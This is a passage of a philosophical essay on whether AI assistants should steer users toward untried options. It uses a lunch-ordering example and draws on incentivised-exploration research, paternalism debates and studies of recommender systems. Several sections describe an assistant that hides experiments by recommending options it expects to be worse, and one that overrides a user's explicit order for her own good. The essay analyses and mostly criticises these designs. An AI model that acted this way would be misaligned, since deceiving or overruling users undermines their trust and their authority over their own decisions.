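The assistant has so far steered her for her own sake, but a system that serves many people may also need someone to try the curry so that it can advise everyone else. *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* (2020) describes the obstacle: each user bears all the downside of her own exploration, while the benefits go to many later users. If the system tells everyone everything it knows, too few people volunteer to explore. In research on incentivised exploration, economists and computer scientists study how a system that can only make recommendations could get people to explore anyway.

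Kremer, Mansour and Perry set out the basic form of the problem in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (2014). People arrive one at a time, and each chooses once between two options whose worth is fixed but unknown at first. Only the system has access to the results of earlier choices. It is designed to make the average result as good as possible, while each person cares only about her own.

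Suppose a new kitchen sells soup and curry to an office where everyone has the same tastes, and each person orders from it once. Everyone knows the odds. The soup is worth 2 or 8 with equal probability, so it averages 5. The curry is worth 12 with probability one third and 0 otherwise, so it averages 4, regardless of how good the soup is. The first customer therefore orders soup, and only the assistant learns what it is worth. Our office worker orders second.

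An honest assistant recommends the curry if the soup is worth 2 and the soup if it is worth 8. She can expect a lunch worth (4 + 8)/2 = 6, compared with 5 without advice. But if the soup is worth 8, nobody will ever try the curry, even though there is a one in three chance that it is better.

Now suppose that the assistant always recommends the curry when the soup is worth 2, but also recommends it with probability p when the soup is worth 8. If she hears "curry", the expected value of the soup is

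$$E[\text{soup} \mid \text{curry recommended}] = \frac{2 + 8p}{1 + p}$$

It makes sense for her to follow the advice as long as this is at most 4, which is true for p up to ½. At that limit, the assistant recommends the curry three times out of four. A third of those recommendations are experiments, and she can't tell which ones. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (2015) uses the same idea in a more general setting and hides one round of exploration among many rounds of exploitation.

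The third customer is easier to persuade, because by then the assistant may know the curry is excellent. In this example, she would follow a recommendation to try the curry even if the assistant ran all its remaining experiments on her. The expected values for each customer, with p at its limit of ½, are as follows.

| Customer | No advice | Assistant tells everything | Hidden experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
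| First | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Third | 5 | 6.67 | 6 |
| Fourth and later | 5 | 6.67 | 7.33 |

Hidden experiments leave the second and third customers a combined 1.67 worse off than full openness would. Everyone after that gains 0.67, so the office as a whole is ahead by the sixth customer. Kremer and colleagues prove that, under the best policy in their model, only a limited number of people have to explore, however long the line is. As the line gets longer, the average loss per person, compared with a planner who could give orders, shrinks toward zero. The method fails if the first option can never be worse than the average value of the second. For example, if the soup were worth either 5 or 8, no policy could get anyone to try the curry.

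The scheme's defenders can point out that nobody does worse on average than she would with no advice, but that is a low standard. The second customer's expected lunch is worth 6 − 2p, so she does worse than she would with honest advice from the same assistant whenever p is above zero. At the limit, the experiments cancel the whole benefit of the advice, and she does no better than she would with none.

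A better defence is that people might agree to the scheme beforehand. Kremer and colleagues note that if people know nothing about their place in line, each person's interest no longer conflicts with the average. With a hundred customers in random order, each can expect a lunch worth about 7.27 under hidden experiments and 6.64 under full openness, which is a good reason to sign up. But an assistant's owner who relies on this argument could ask people whether they want to take part.

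Whether the experiments manipulate the office worker depends partly on what she knows. In the model, everyone knows the policy, including how often the assistant experiments. She is like a patient in a blinded drug trial, who knows she may be getting a placebo but not whether she is. The influence is at most half hidden, since she can take the policy into account when she decides. Real users usually know much less. Kremer and colleagues report that a co-founder of the navigation company Waze admitted that Waze sometimes recommends a route precisely because it has no information about that route. A driver who assumes she is getting the fastest known route is under a hidden influence.

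On the trickery account, whether a recommendation is manipulative depends largely on what it means. If it means only that following the advice is, on average, no worse than ignoring it, the recommendation is true even at the limit. But if the customer reasonably takes it to mean that the assistant expects her to prefer the curry, an assistant that knows the soup is worth 8 is tricking her into believing something false, however much later customers benefit.

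The scheme would also fail if the assistant gave the kind of explanation that Brown wants. If it told her why it was recommending the curry, she would know that the soup was worth 8 and order that. Gossip could have the same effect. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) studies what happens when people may have information from elsewhere, such as from a friend who has already eaten at the restaurant. In one example, each person has an even chance of having seen all the earlier results, and the system can't tell who has. If the first option turns out well, no recommendation to explore is acceptable to everyone, so the system never learns about the second.

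Chakarov and colleagues propose that the system send people information instead of telling them what to choose. They assume only that people avoid options that are clearly inferior given what they know. In one example, a suitable policy shrinks the average loss per person toward zero, though in other cases no policy does. Sending information gives people more room to decide for themselves, but the system still chooses what to tell them in order to get enough of them to explore.

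Microsoft Research's *Incentivizing information explorers (when they’d really rather exploit)* describes work by Nicole Immorlica and colleagues (2019) on users whose tastes differ by type, such as travellers who do or don't want a hotel that allows pets. This variety helps when the system has access to each person's type, because what it learns from one type can enable it to get another to explore, but it can hurt when types are private, because the system can't determine whether a bad result reflects the option or the person. Developers of a system that experiments on its users therefore have a reason to collect as much information about them as possible, which would also make it easier to manipulate those users in other ways.

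### Whether honest steering would work

Hiding the experiment is necessary in these models because each person chooses once and leaves. But the office worker orders lunch every day, so she can benefit from her own experiments. Even if she already knew that the soup was worth 8, three later lunches would be enough to make up her expected loss on the curry. The assistant could tell her this, and she would have a good reason to try the curry. Secrecy helps when the benefits go to other people, but an assistant that steers her for her own benefit usually doesn't need it, at least if she is patient and responds to reasons.

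However, people may not respond to plain reasons. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) reports two randomised studies, one on instant coffee and one on hotel bookings, with 529 participants in total. A recommender matched products to participants' stated preferences, and a language model explained each recommendation. Some explanations mentioned only these preferences. Others added plain facts about sustainability, framed the same facts more persuasively, or appealed to what other people choose.

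Adding the plain facts to the explanations barely changed what people chose, although they rated those explanations more highly than the ones without facts. Sustainable options made up 69% of choices with the framed version and 67% with the appeal to other people's behaviour. Halimeh and colleagues consider this compatible with autonomy because every option remained available and only the wording changed. A critic of hidden influence would be less comfortable, because the presentation affected choices much more than the facts did.

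The result doesn't show that honest steering fails. The plain explanations disclosed facts about the products, but no group was told that the wording was meant to influence their choice. To test whether a nudge still works when people know about it, a study would have to give two groups the same framing and tell only one of them its purpose. The subject could also matter, since a shopper may not care much about the environmental record of her coffee, whereas the office worker presumably cares whether she would enjoy her lunch. Telling the office worker that the curry uses spices she has liked elsewhere might therefore influence her more than a plain fact about sustainability influenced the coffee buyers.

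## The objection from paternalism

An assistant could be open with the office worker and still treat her like a child. Suppose it tells her that it is ordering her the curry today for her own good, and that she can go back to soup tomorrow. She might object that she is an adult and that what she eats for lunch is her own decision.

According to Gerald Dworkin's entry *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person acts paternalistically toward another by interfering with her liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because he believes that this will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her good.

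Ordering her curry when she asked for soup meets all of these conditions. An unprompted suggestion doesn't, since it leaves her as free as she was before. Defaults are harder to classify. She can change the order, so her liberty seems intact, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a hidden influence limits someone's autonomy if, on learning of it, she would reject it and it would stop working. By that test, a curry default limits her autonomy if it works only because she hasn't noticed it, but not if she would leave it in place after noticing.

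An assistant that orders the curry because the restaurant paid it to is doing something different from paternalism, and worse. The objection applies to well-meaning assistants, which are the ones that supporters of steering have in mind.

In an earlier essay also titled *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill against interfering with people for their own good, even when the interference might benefit them. One is utilitarian and can establish only a presumption against interfering. The other rests on the absolute value of free choice, and Dworkin thinks that even this argument permits some paternalism. Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, for example, because they would lose their freedom to choose from then on. The office worker who orders soup today remains free to order curry tomorrow, so a supporter of steering cannot defend imposing curry on her once as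 a way to protect her future freedom, even if it would make her choices better informed for years.

### Means and ends

Paternalists can interfere with the means people choose or with their ends. Stopping a man from jumping out of a window corrects a mistake about means if he believes he will float down, but it overrules an end if he is jumping because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) gives satellite navigation as an example of means paternalism, since the driver chooses the destination and the device finds a better route than she would.

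Steering the office worker toward the curry looks like means paternalism if she wants the most enjoyable lunch. But that is the assistant's description of her goal, and she might say that she wants lentil soup, or a lunch she needn't think about. Almost any interference with ends can be presented as help with means if we describe the ends generally enough. Parents who push their son into medicine can say that he wants to be happy and has misjudged how to achieve it. A fairer test is to ask her beforehand what she wants from lunch and hold the assistant to her answer. The assistant could then suggest curry if she had asked for something filling for under ten pounds, but not if she had asked for soup.

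The comparison with satellite navigation also works only if the user already knows what she wants, and someone who has tried very little may still be finding out. This hardly matters when an assistant suggests a new lunch, but if it steers her toward a month in a monastery, she might come back with different goals. Neither her old goals nor her new ones would then be an obviously fair test of the advice.

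"Soft" paternalists would interfere only to make sure that a person is acting voluntarily and knows what he is doing. Mill's example is a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If we can't warn him, we may hold him back until we find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist has to let him. An assistant that checks once whether the office worker knows about the curry is doing something similar but much milder.

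A soft paternalist should respect the office worker's choice of soup if she has heard about the curry and decided that she can live without trying it. Someone might argue that soft paternalism demands more, because an informed preference takes account of what each option is like to experience, and so she can't knowingly choose soup until she has eaten the curry. The same argument would let the assistant make her try everything on the menu. But unlike the man at the bridge, who mistakenly thinks it is safe, she is well aware that she doesn't know how the curry tastes, so her choice to go without it is voluntary.

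### "As judged by themselves"

The best-known defence of mild paternalism comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Nudge* (2008), they recommend changing how people encounter a choice in ways that predictably alter their behaviour, without forbidding any option or significantly changing the economic incentives. They want to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden stresses that this means the choosers' own judgement, as opposed to that of whoever designs the nudge. According to Sunstein, he and Thaler accept the charge of paternalism, and they meant the phrase to limit what a paternalist may do, not to rebut the charge.

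It is often clear what the phrase requires. One of Sunstein's characters, Luke, has heart disease, forgets his pills and is glad when his doctor texts to remind him. Another, Ted, wants to stop smoking and is glad when gruesome pictures on the cigarette packet finally get him to quit. Both want the result beforehand and approve of it afterwards. If the office worker has complained about being in a rut, she is in much the same position.

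The phrase is less clear if she is content with her soup. Sunstein acknowledges that it could refer to people's judgement before the nudge, their judgement after it, or the judgement they would make with all the relevant information and no bias. For the office worker, these could favour three different dishes. On Monday she says soup is best. The assistant steers her toward the curry all week, and on Friday she says curry is best. If she had known everything about the menu, including how each dish would make her feel later in the afternoon, she would have picked the noodle salad.

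If the assistant goes by what she says on Monday, it can steer her only toward options she already wants to try. That rules out most of what supporters of steering hope to do.

If the assistant goes by the office worker's judgement on Friday, it may get credit for whatever it persuaded her to choose. Sunstein describes Mary, whose health insurer enrols her in a cheap Bronze plan by default. She prefers Bronze, but in a parallel world where the default is an expensive Gold plan, she prefers Gold. She approves either way, so the insurer can't use her approval to decide which default to set, and Sunstein concedes that it would need to assess her welfare some other way. He adds that requiring later approval still rules some things out. By that test, the assistant has failed if the office worker hates the curry.

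In his reply to Sunstein, Sugden doubts that people's later judgements are stable. Another of Sunstein's characters, Thomas, agrees to an operation because his doctor emphasised what he would lose without it. Sugden imagines that, shortly before the operation, Thomas reads a website that emphasises the risks and wishes he had refused. If someone's preferences depended on context before a nudge, they may still depend on it afterwards. The office worker might praise the curry while reading the assistant's description of it, then miss her soup when a colleague opens some at the next desk.

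This argument is stronger against nudges than against trials. People don't learn how a salad tastes when it is moved to the front of a cafeteria counter, but the office worker learns a lot about curry by eating it. After a week of curry, her opinion of it rests on better evidence than before, unless the week changed her tastes instead of revealing them, which is a separate dispute.

### The attack on preference purification

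Sugden thinks Thaler and Sunstein need the fully informed judgement to decide between the judgements people make in different contexts. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) examines how economists try to reconstruct it. These economists treat a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes, try to work out what she would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, and take those "purified" preferences as the measure of her welfare.

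An inconsistency between two choices doesn't show which one was the mistake. In one experiment the paper discusses, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had already received the mug and were deciding whether to sell it valued it at $7.12. The difference looks irrational, but we can't tell whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low, and there may be no correct figure.

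Infante and colleagues develop the point with Joe, an ordinary man who picks cake or fruit according to which is more prominent on a cafeteria counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect attention, memory, reasoning and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but those facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, he can take whichever is more prominent, as Joe does, without making an error of reasoning. Correcting all of Joe's errors therefore might not reveal a preference for either one.

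To guarantee that it would, economists have to assume that every person contains what Infante and colleagues call an "inner rational agent", with a complete and consistent set of preferences, trapped inside a shell of faulty psychology. Infante and colleagues argue that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. Slow, reflective thinking need not be one, because psychologists who separate it from fast, automatic thinking regard it as a later evolutionary addition, which may mainly support the older system and need not be able to settle every choice by itself.

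A defender of purification can do without the inner agent and ask only whether a person's actual attitudes fit together. If the office worker worries about her blood pressure, knows that the soup is very salty and regrets it most afternoons, it seems right that she would be more consistent if she ordered something else. But we can infer this only from her other attitudes, and we can't infer from them whether she would like the curry more than the soup.

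Trying an unfamiliar curry might show a diner whether she likes it. Even the hypothetical SuperReasoner, with access to every publication and database, could not look up how it would taste to her. Steering her toward a trial gives her new information, so the objection that people may have no hidden preferences to discover applies less strongly to it than to nudges that merely correct for framing. The objection matters more if she has eaten two dishes many times and still orders whichever the app lists first, because she may then have no hidden favourite. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, which presents an impossibility result, finds that economists' approaches differ mainly in whether they give priority to consumer sovereignty or to preferences that don't vary with context. An assistant's designers would face the same choice here, because the diner's choices vary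 with context.

### What a planner would have to know

Even if the office worker has a settled informed preference, someone has to find out what it is. In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, Rizzo and Whitman (2009) borrow an argument Friedrich Hayek used against socialist central planning. Hayek thought no planner could gather the scattered knowledge that individuals have of their own circumstances. Rizzo and Whitman list six things a paternalist policymaker would have to know or take into account. Applied to lunch, they might be:

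1. Her true preferences, as opposed to what she happens to order.
2. The strength of each bias, such as how much of her dislike of coconut comes from one bad meal.
3. What she already does to correct her own mistakes, and how steering would affect it. She may stick to soup because she overspends whenever she browses a menu.
4. How her biases interact. If she is too wary of new food and too easily swayed by photographs, curing the wariness alone could make her choices worse.
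5. Which good habits she might lose, such as asking colleagues what they recommend.
6. How people differ in all these respects.

Rizzo and Whitman conclude that we can't presume such paternalism makes people better off. They also expect policymakers who lack this knowledge to fall back on their own preferences.

A personal assistant has advantages over a government. It can treat its user differently from her neighbour, which addresses much of the last item, and it can ask her about the rest. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that goes further and infers people's motivations from their everyday interactions with software. The paper acknowledges a risk of paternalism, partly because AI systems often phrase subjective judgements as if they were authoritative, and suggests letting users edit what the system proposes. But even a cooperative user can't tell the assistant everything.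 Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, stress that people's decisions draw on tacit knowledge that they may be unable to put into words.

A supporter of steering can reply that the assistant needn't know what she would prefer, since the purpose of a trial is to find out. With enough lunches ahead of her, even a slim chance that the curry is better makes it worth trying. This reply greatly reduces what the assistant has to know, but it still has to know how much the soup is worth to her, which the earlier calculations took to be 6. Suppose the soup also settles her stomach before afternoon meetings, a benefit she has never mentioned, and this is worth another 4. Then the soup is worth 10 and the curry at most 9, so no number of later lunches would justify the trial. How much harm such mistakes do in practice is partly an empirical question.

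### Whether keeping the final choice makes steering neutral

The best reply to the whole objection is that steering a user toward a trial takes no side on which option is better. The assistant gets her to taste both the curry and the soup, and then she decides. On this view, the assistant has only made sure that she has the evidence to judge for herself.

If the assistant replaces the soup a user ordered, she can still choose tomorrow's lunch but not today's. If it only suggests dishes, and she accepts five suggestions in a year from a menu with 39 dishes she hasn't tried, 34 remain untried at the end of the year. She has judged the five fairly, but the assistant picked them, and its choice must have reflected some view of what might be good for her. If its designers think people should eat less meat, all five might be vegetarian. Choosing at random would remove that bias, but somebody would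 still have to decide which restaurants to include.

*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the related point that people who delegate tasks to an AI system may be able to decide whether to use what it produces without controlling the actions it carries out. It examines whether users can revise an earlier instruction and keep authority over what the assistant does. The lunch assistant would do better by this standard if she could see the other 34 dishes and tell it to choose differently.

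The reply also assumes that she can go back to how things were. She can't if the curry triggers a severe allergy, and people who move abroad or have a child can't return to the life they had before. Even a harmless trial can be partly irreversible. Suppose the soup is worth 6 to her and the curry 8, but she can afford curry only once a week, and after tasting it she finds the soup bland and values it at 5. Five soups used to give her 30 a week. Now she gets 8 + 4 × 5 = 28, so she is worse off, even though she liked the curry and still has every choice she had before.

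The user's final choice protects her quite well when trials take little money or effort, can be reversed, and she can see the alternatives, but much less when a trial would change her circumstances or tastes.

### Whether an assistant can avoid steering

Supporters of steering reply that an app listing dishes has to put one of them first, and people tend to choose what they see first. Sunstein and Thaler made this argument about a cafeteria director, who has to put the food somewhere. According to Infante and colleagues, Sunstein and Thaler called the anti-paternalist position "incoherent" because the director can't give customers what they would choose on their own if their choices depend on how the food is arranged. Sunstein and Thaler concluded that she may as well arrange it to benefit the customers.

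This is a good argument against anyone who wants an assistant to have no influence. A designer who knows that listing dishes alphabetically will lead hundreds of people to a lunch they won't enjoy is partly responsible for that result. But the argument doesn't show that paternalism is unavoidable. On Dworkin's definition, paternalism requires interfering with someone for her own good, and a designer can sort dishes by price or preparation time without any view about what is good for the user. The designer can also let the user choose the order.

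The counter-reply applies only to how an assistant arranges a list, because that is the only kind of steering it can't avoid. If the office worker types "lentil soup", the assistant can order lentil soup. It doesn't have to suggest curry, mention it again on Thursday or send it anyway.

When the assistant has to pick an order, it can explain its choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well when people knew it had been chosen because defaults are usually effective. If the same is true for lunch, the assistant could label its list "new dishes first, because people often pick what they see first" without making the order less effective.

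Scale gives another reason to let users control the order. A popular assistant could influence what a whole city tries, while a cafeteria director arranges only one counter. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) warns that nudging on this scale could turn soft paternalism into "a kind of soft totalitarianism", partly by inhibiting decentralised learning. The mechanism is plausible, even if the phrase is strong for suggestions about lunch. If everyone gets the same suggestions, fewer people happen on something better and learn that the suggestions were poor. An assistant that gave different people different suggestions would avoid that problem, but it would still be deciding for them where to look.

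### Consent in advance

The office worker could also ask for all this, for example by telling the assistant, "Surprise me on Fridays." Suber (1999), in *Paternalism*, also makes lack of consent part of the definition of paternalism. So if the assistant chooses a curry for her on Friday, that isn't paternalistic, even though she didn't know it was coming. Sugden takes a similar view of satellite navigation, which he compares to hiring a mechanic or a gardener. He says that if all voluntarily hired expertise were paternalistic, the concept would lose any useful meaning.

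Advance consent could also show how many people want an assistant to steer them. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, and 70% agreed that they had some issue of self-control, large or small. Sugden thinks this is very easy to agree with and would rather count how many people use tools that restrain them. He mentions a betting firm with 2.7 million online users, whose "panic button" locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one for every 900 users. Gamblers aren't representative of diners, and some who need the button won't press it. Still, an assistant's developers could offer a "surprise me" setting, leave it off by default, and see who turns it on.

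Her consent covers only what she could reasonably have had in mind. Asking for a surprise lunch doesn't permit the assistant to ignore her allergies or book her a surprise holiday. She can also change her mind. If she says on Friday morning that she wants soup after all, the assistant should order soup, because she never asked to be held to her request for surprises. A gambler who locks his account has asked to be held to his decision, so there is a better case for letting his earlier request override what he wants later.

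Some philosophers require only hypothetical consent, and consider paternalism justified when everyone would agree to it given suitable knowledge and motivation. This may be a reasonable defense of seat-belt laws. For an assistant, it raises the earlier difficulty again, because the designers would have to work out what a better-informed office worker would say, even though the assistant can ask her.

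Actual consent can be unreliable too. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), which proposes a framework for governing human-like AI, notes that a person who has gradually handed her judgement over to a system may be entirely satisfied. It concludes that surface consent is not evidence of autonomy, and that we should look at how she reached her decision, including whether she had real alternatives and whether her reasons were her own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found users who treated the AI as an authority and others who appeared to follow its scripts word for word in personal decisions that depended on their values. Signs of potential disempowerment also became more common over time in user feedback data, though the study couldn't determine why. If the office worker asks for surprises because she no longer trusts herself to choose lunch,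 her request is a weaker defence of steering than if she asks because she is bored.

The assistant still shouldn't overrule a request it considers insufficiently autonomous, because that would be paternalistic too. Lang (2025) proposes in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* that personalised AI advisors practise "co-reasoning", in which the user takes part in the deliberation and the decision. The advisor also pushes the user to confront discrepancies between the values she states, the values she aspires to and what she does. A lunch assistant could remind the office worker that in January she asked for a surprise every Friday, but that she has cancelled the last six and ordered soup instead, and then ask whether she wants to keep the arrangement.

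## A middle position in which the assistant informs and the person decides

The office worker may not know that the kitchen makes a mild curry, or that her last fifty lunches were all soup. The middle position is roughly that an assistant should tell her both things and then order whatever she asks for. Its supporters accept that she may have tried too little, but insist that what she eats is her decision. The assistant may therefore bring up the curry unprompted and give its real reasons, but it shouldn't make curry the default, and it should never order curry when she asks for soup.

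On this view the assistant succeeds if she ends up knowing more about her options, even if she sticks with soup. This only works if a conversation can teach her enough to decide well.

### What a conversation can teach

The economist Phillip Nelson introduced the distinction between search goods and experience goods in 1970. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, which buyers without expert knowledge can't easily judge even after using them. The office worker can check the price of her soup before she orders and its taste when she eats it, but she may never find out whether the lentils were organic.

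Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, apply the distinction to individual features of a product. Their model of a user, CoPref, starts with someone who has formed preferences about only a few features. A first-time hiker shopping for boots can name a budget, but she can't say what lug depth she wants if she has never heard of it. The assistant's task depends on the kind of feature.

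| Kind of feature | What the person needs | What the assistant can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Only to think about it | Ask a question | Price |
| Experience | To see real options | Show examples | Sequins on a dress |
| Credence | Some expert knowledge | Explain | Viscose or lyocell fabric |

Examples and explanations also work for search features, but a question can't settle an experience or credence feature.

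Saracay and colleagues tested the model on 25 people who imagined buying a sweater. Participants considered ten features in turn, and for each one they could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. All of them asked for help at least once. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% after an explanation. They differed in which features they needed help with (gender was the only one that everybody treated alike), so an assistant can't use the same script for everyone.

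### Why current assistants teach people so little

Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a test in which an AI shopping assistant talks to a simulated CoPref user for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The user picks one, judging only by the preferences she has formed so far. CoShop has 100 simulated users for each of fashion, films and books, all based on real customers. The assistant and user succeed if the user picks the last item that the real customer bought or rated highly.

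Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the full list of a user's preferences, but when it had to talk to the user first, the two succeeded only 27.6% of the time. Across the five models tested, the highest success rate in any category was 56%, by GPT-5.2 in fashion. The best results for films and books were 46% and 20%.

The models were mostly good at searching, but the users learned too little from them. On average, no model got users to form more than 54% of their possible preferences in any category. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57% of the time with users who could answer any question about their tastes, but only 27.7% of the time with CoPref users. It used a fifth of its questions to confirm something users had already said. None of the models volunteered explanations of technical features, and when they showed examples, they often described only the features the user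 already cared about. In fashion, GPT-5.2 included the right item in its recommendations 65% of the time, but in about one in seven of those cases the user picked something else.

Part of the problem was easy to fix. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of its examples with complete ones from the catalogue, its average success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Both models that got access to the user's past ratings did worse in all three categories. The results also give a reason to let the person decide, because users with complete descriptions and fully formed preferences picked the right item more often than the models did with their first choices.

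These results come from simulated users, and some of the assumptions behind them are odd. The researchers used purchase histories to decide which features each user would need help with, so every simulated reader needed an explanation before having a preference about a book's author. CoShop also can't show whether people would be happier with something new. A version built from the office worker's lunches would probably count lentil soup as the right answer and the curry as a failure, even if she would have loved it.

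### Training a model to help people find out what they want

Kim and colleagues used simulated users to train models as well as to test them. In DiscoverLLM, each user starts with a few broad wishes, which branch into more specific ones. For example, a user may want a poem about an animal, more specifically a pet, and more specifically still a cat. She can ask only for what she has already realised she wants. If she has only got as far as "pet", she can't answer an open question about what kind, but she will recognise the wish for a cat if the model writes about one or asks whether she would like one. A poem about a dog may also bring her closer to realising that she wants a cat, because people learn partly from seeing what they don't want.

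The researchers made these trees from existing stories, articles and drawings. They had a language model list what each work contained and then make the list steadily more abstract. During training, each reply earned a reward of

$$R = \left(|I_{t+1}| - |I_t|\right) - \min\left(\lambda \max(0,\, n - \tau),\, 1\right)$$

where I<sub>t</sub> is the set of wishes the user has recognised by turn t, n is the length of the reply, τ is the length above which the penalty begins, and λ sets how fast it grows. A reply therefore earns one point for each wish it brings to light and loses at most one for being long. Kim and colleagues trained two small models, first to imitate the conversations that scored well and then to prefer better replies to worse ones. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, also practised directly against the simulated users.

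This reward suits the middle position better than a reward for getting people to try things. The assistant does equally well whether the office worker realises that she likes soup because it is quick or that she wants something spicier.

In creative writing, the fully trained Qwen model scored 45.2% for uncovering users' wishes, compared with 39.0% for the original model when it was instructed to help users explore. Its conversations were also 32% shorter. In technical writing, the other model, Llama 3.1, did not improve with training (49.1% before, 49.0% after). Even the best models produced final drafts that met well under half of the users' most specific wishes.

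Kim and colleagues also asked 75 people to write something with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used the trained version, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original and 72% for the original with instructions. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. Some participants felt the trained model anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options "overwhelming". This problem was worse in a version trained only by imitation, which often offered options or questions three turns in a row. An office worker with twenty minutes for lunch would probably soon switch off such an assistant.

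### Starting the conversation

The shopper and the writer had asked for help. Someone who is content with her soup, or is bored with it but can't think of anything else, may never ask. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* describes Red-Rec, an app for people who are bored in this way. In interviews with 12 daily users of Chinese content apps, all said their feeds got repetitive. Nine had wanted something different but couldn't say what, and one explained, "I can't search for a hobby I haven't heard of."

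After someone has scrolled past about 20 posts, Red-Rec offers to describe her feed. It might tell her that 75% of it is food and fashion and that she tends to pause on travel posts. She can click on a vague request, such as more travel, less food or something completely new. The app asks at most one further question, then starts replacing 20–30% of the posts each time the feed refreshes. The same share of workday lunches would be about one new dish a week, much like the Friday surprise the office worker asked for earlier.

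The researchers then compared Red-Rec with an ordinary chat window, giving each to 14 people. Those with Red-Rec looked at an average of 7.4 categories of post in fifteen minutes, compared with 4.1 for those with the chat window. The Red-Rec group also felt more strongly that they were actively exploring and had influence over the recommendations. Half of the chat window group didn't open it in the first five minutes, usually because they didn't know what to say. The two groups gave similar ratings for how much control they had, though with so few people the study could easily have missed a difference.

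This is good evidence that people who want a change find it easier to choose from a list than to write a request. It is weaker evidence about people who are content, because the researchers had filled about 80% of each feed with two or three topics. The number of categories was also higher partly because Red-Rec itself puts new topics in the feed. People did spend about twice as long on the new posts as on the old ones, so they weren't just scrolling past them. But the study lasted a single session, and the novelty could wear off.

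How often the assistant comments also matters. Nine of the 12 interviewees preferred an app that commented after several minutes of browsing. They saw little point in an app that waited for them to press a button, and one of them said that comments after every refresh felt like "someone looking over my shoulder".

### Controls, questions and the effort they take

An assistant could also let people set how much it explores, as Brown's case for controllable recommenders suggests. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 19 people a mock-up of TikTok with much finer controls than usual. Users could decide how much weight the app gave to their searches, clicks or friends, and whether recent behaviour counted for more than old behaviour. They could also read a diary of how their actions had changed what the app showed them, and use separate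 tools to find more varied content. A lunch assistant with similar controls would let the office worker tell it to ignore last year's soup choices. Participants said the features helped them understand and influence the recommendations, but they were trying out a mock-up in an interview, so we don't know how many would use the controls at home.

All this takes effort, and an assistant that consults people about everything can waste more of their time than its advice is worth. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model the trade-off. A user has n yes-or-no preferences. The assistant asks about k of them and guesses the rest, and if it gets B wrong, her utility is

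$$U = n - k - B$$

so answering a question is as bad for her as one wrong guess. Preferences come in two opposite patterns, and each person departs from her pattern on any given feature with a fixed probability.

Suppose there are ten such preferences about lunch and people depart from their pattern 10% of the time. If the two patterns are equally common, an assistant that asks nothing gets half of the preferences wrong, for an expected utility of 5. One question raises this to 7.38 because the answer helps predict the others. A second question lowers it to 6.56. But if 90% of customers share one pattern, the assistant does best on average by asking nothing and guessing what most people like. Typical customers then have an expected utility of 9 and the rest only 1. Park and colleagues show that an assistant should ask more questions if its designers care about this inequality as well as the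 average.

The model assumes that people can answer the questions. If the office worker has never eaten anything with tamarind, asking her whether she likes it wastes one of the few questions the assistant can ask before answering stops being worth her time. In such cases, it would be better to explain the ingredient or offer her some to try.

### The rules that developers publish

Two large AI companies have published rules for their assistants' behavior that are fairly close to the middle position. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which the company uses to train its Claude models, tells Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life. If she asks Claude to fix a bug in her code in a way it disagrees with, Claude can say so but should then try to do it her way. It should attend to her long-term wellbeing "without being paternalistic" and avoid assuming too much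 about what she "really" wants.

The constitution also covers some unrequested suggestions. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them, because the user probably wants the whole program to work. An assistant that applied this rule to lunch might mention the curry and then order the soup. However, almost everyone wants working code, while the office worker may not want a better lunch. An untried curry isn't a fault in her order, so the comparison works only if she has a goal that the soup may not meet.

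Anthropic accepts forms of reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve. By the same standard, the office worker could leave lunch entirely to her assistant if she would approve of that after thinking it over. But her reflection would draw on what she already knows, so she could approve of ordering soup every day and still be wrong about whether she would prefer the curry. Anthropic's constitution also lists supporting a person's growth as a form of real care, which a supporter of steering could cite in favour of suggesting new things to her.

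*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, as a formal framework for how the company's models should behave, including how they follow instructions and "respect user freedom". In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version, OpenAI wrote that AI should let people explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions, and that it balances users' autonomy against the risk of helping someone do harm. Both statements are mainly about what a model should be willing to do when someone asks, so an assistant could follow them fully without ever suggesting an option the person has not tried.

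### What a description leaves out

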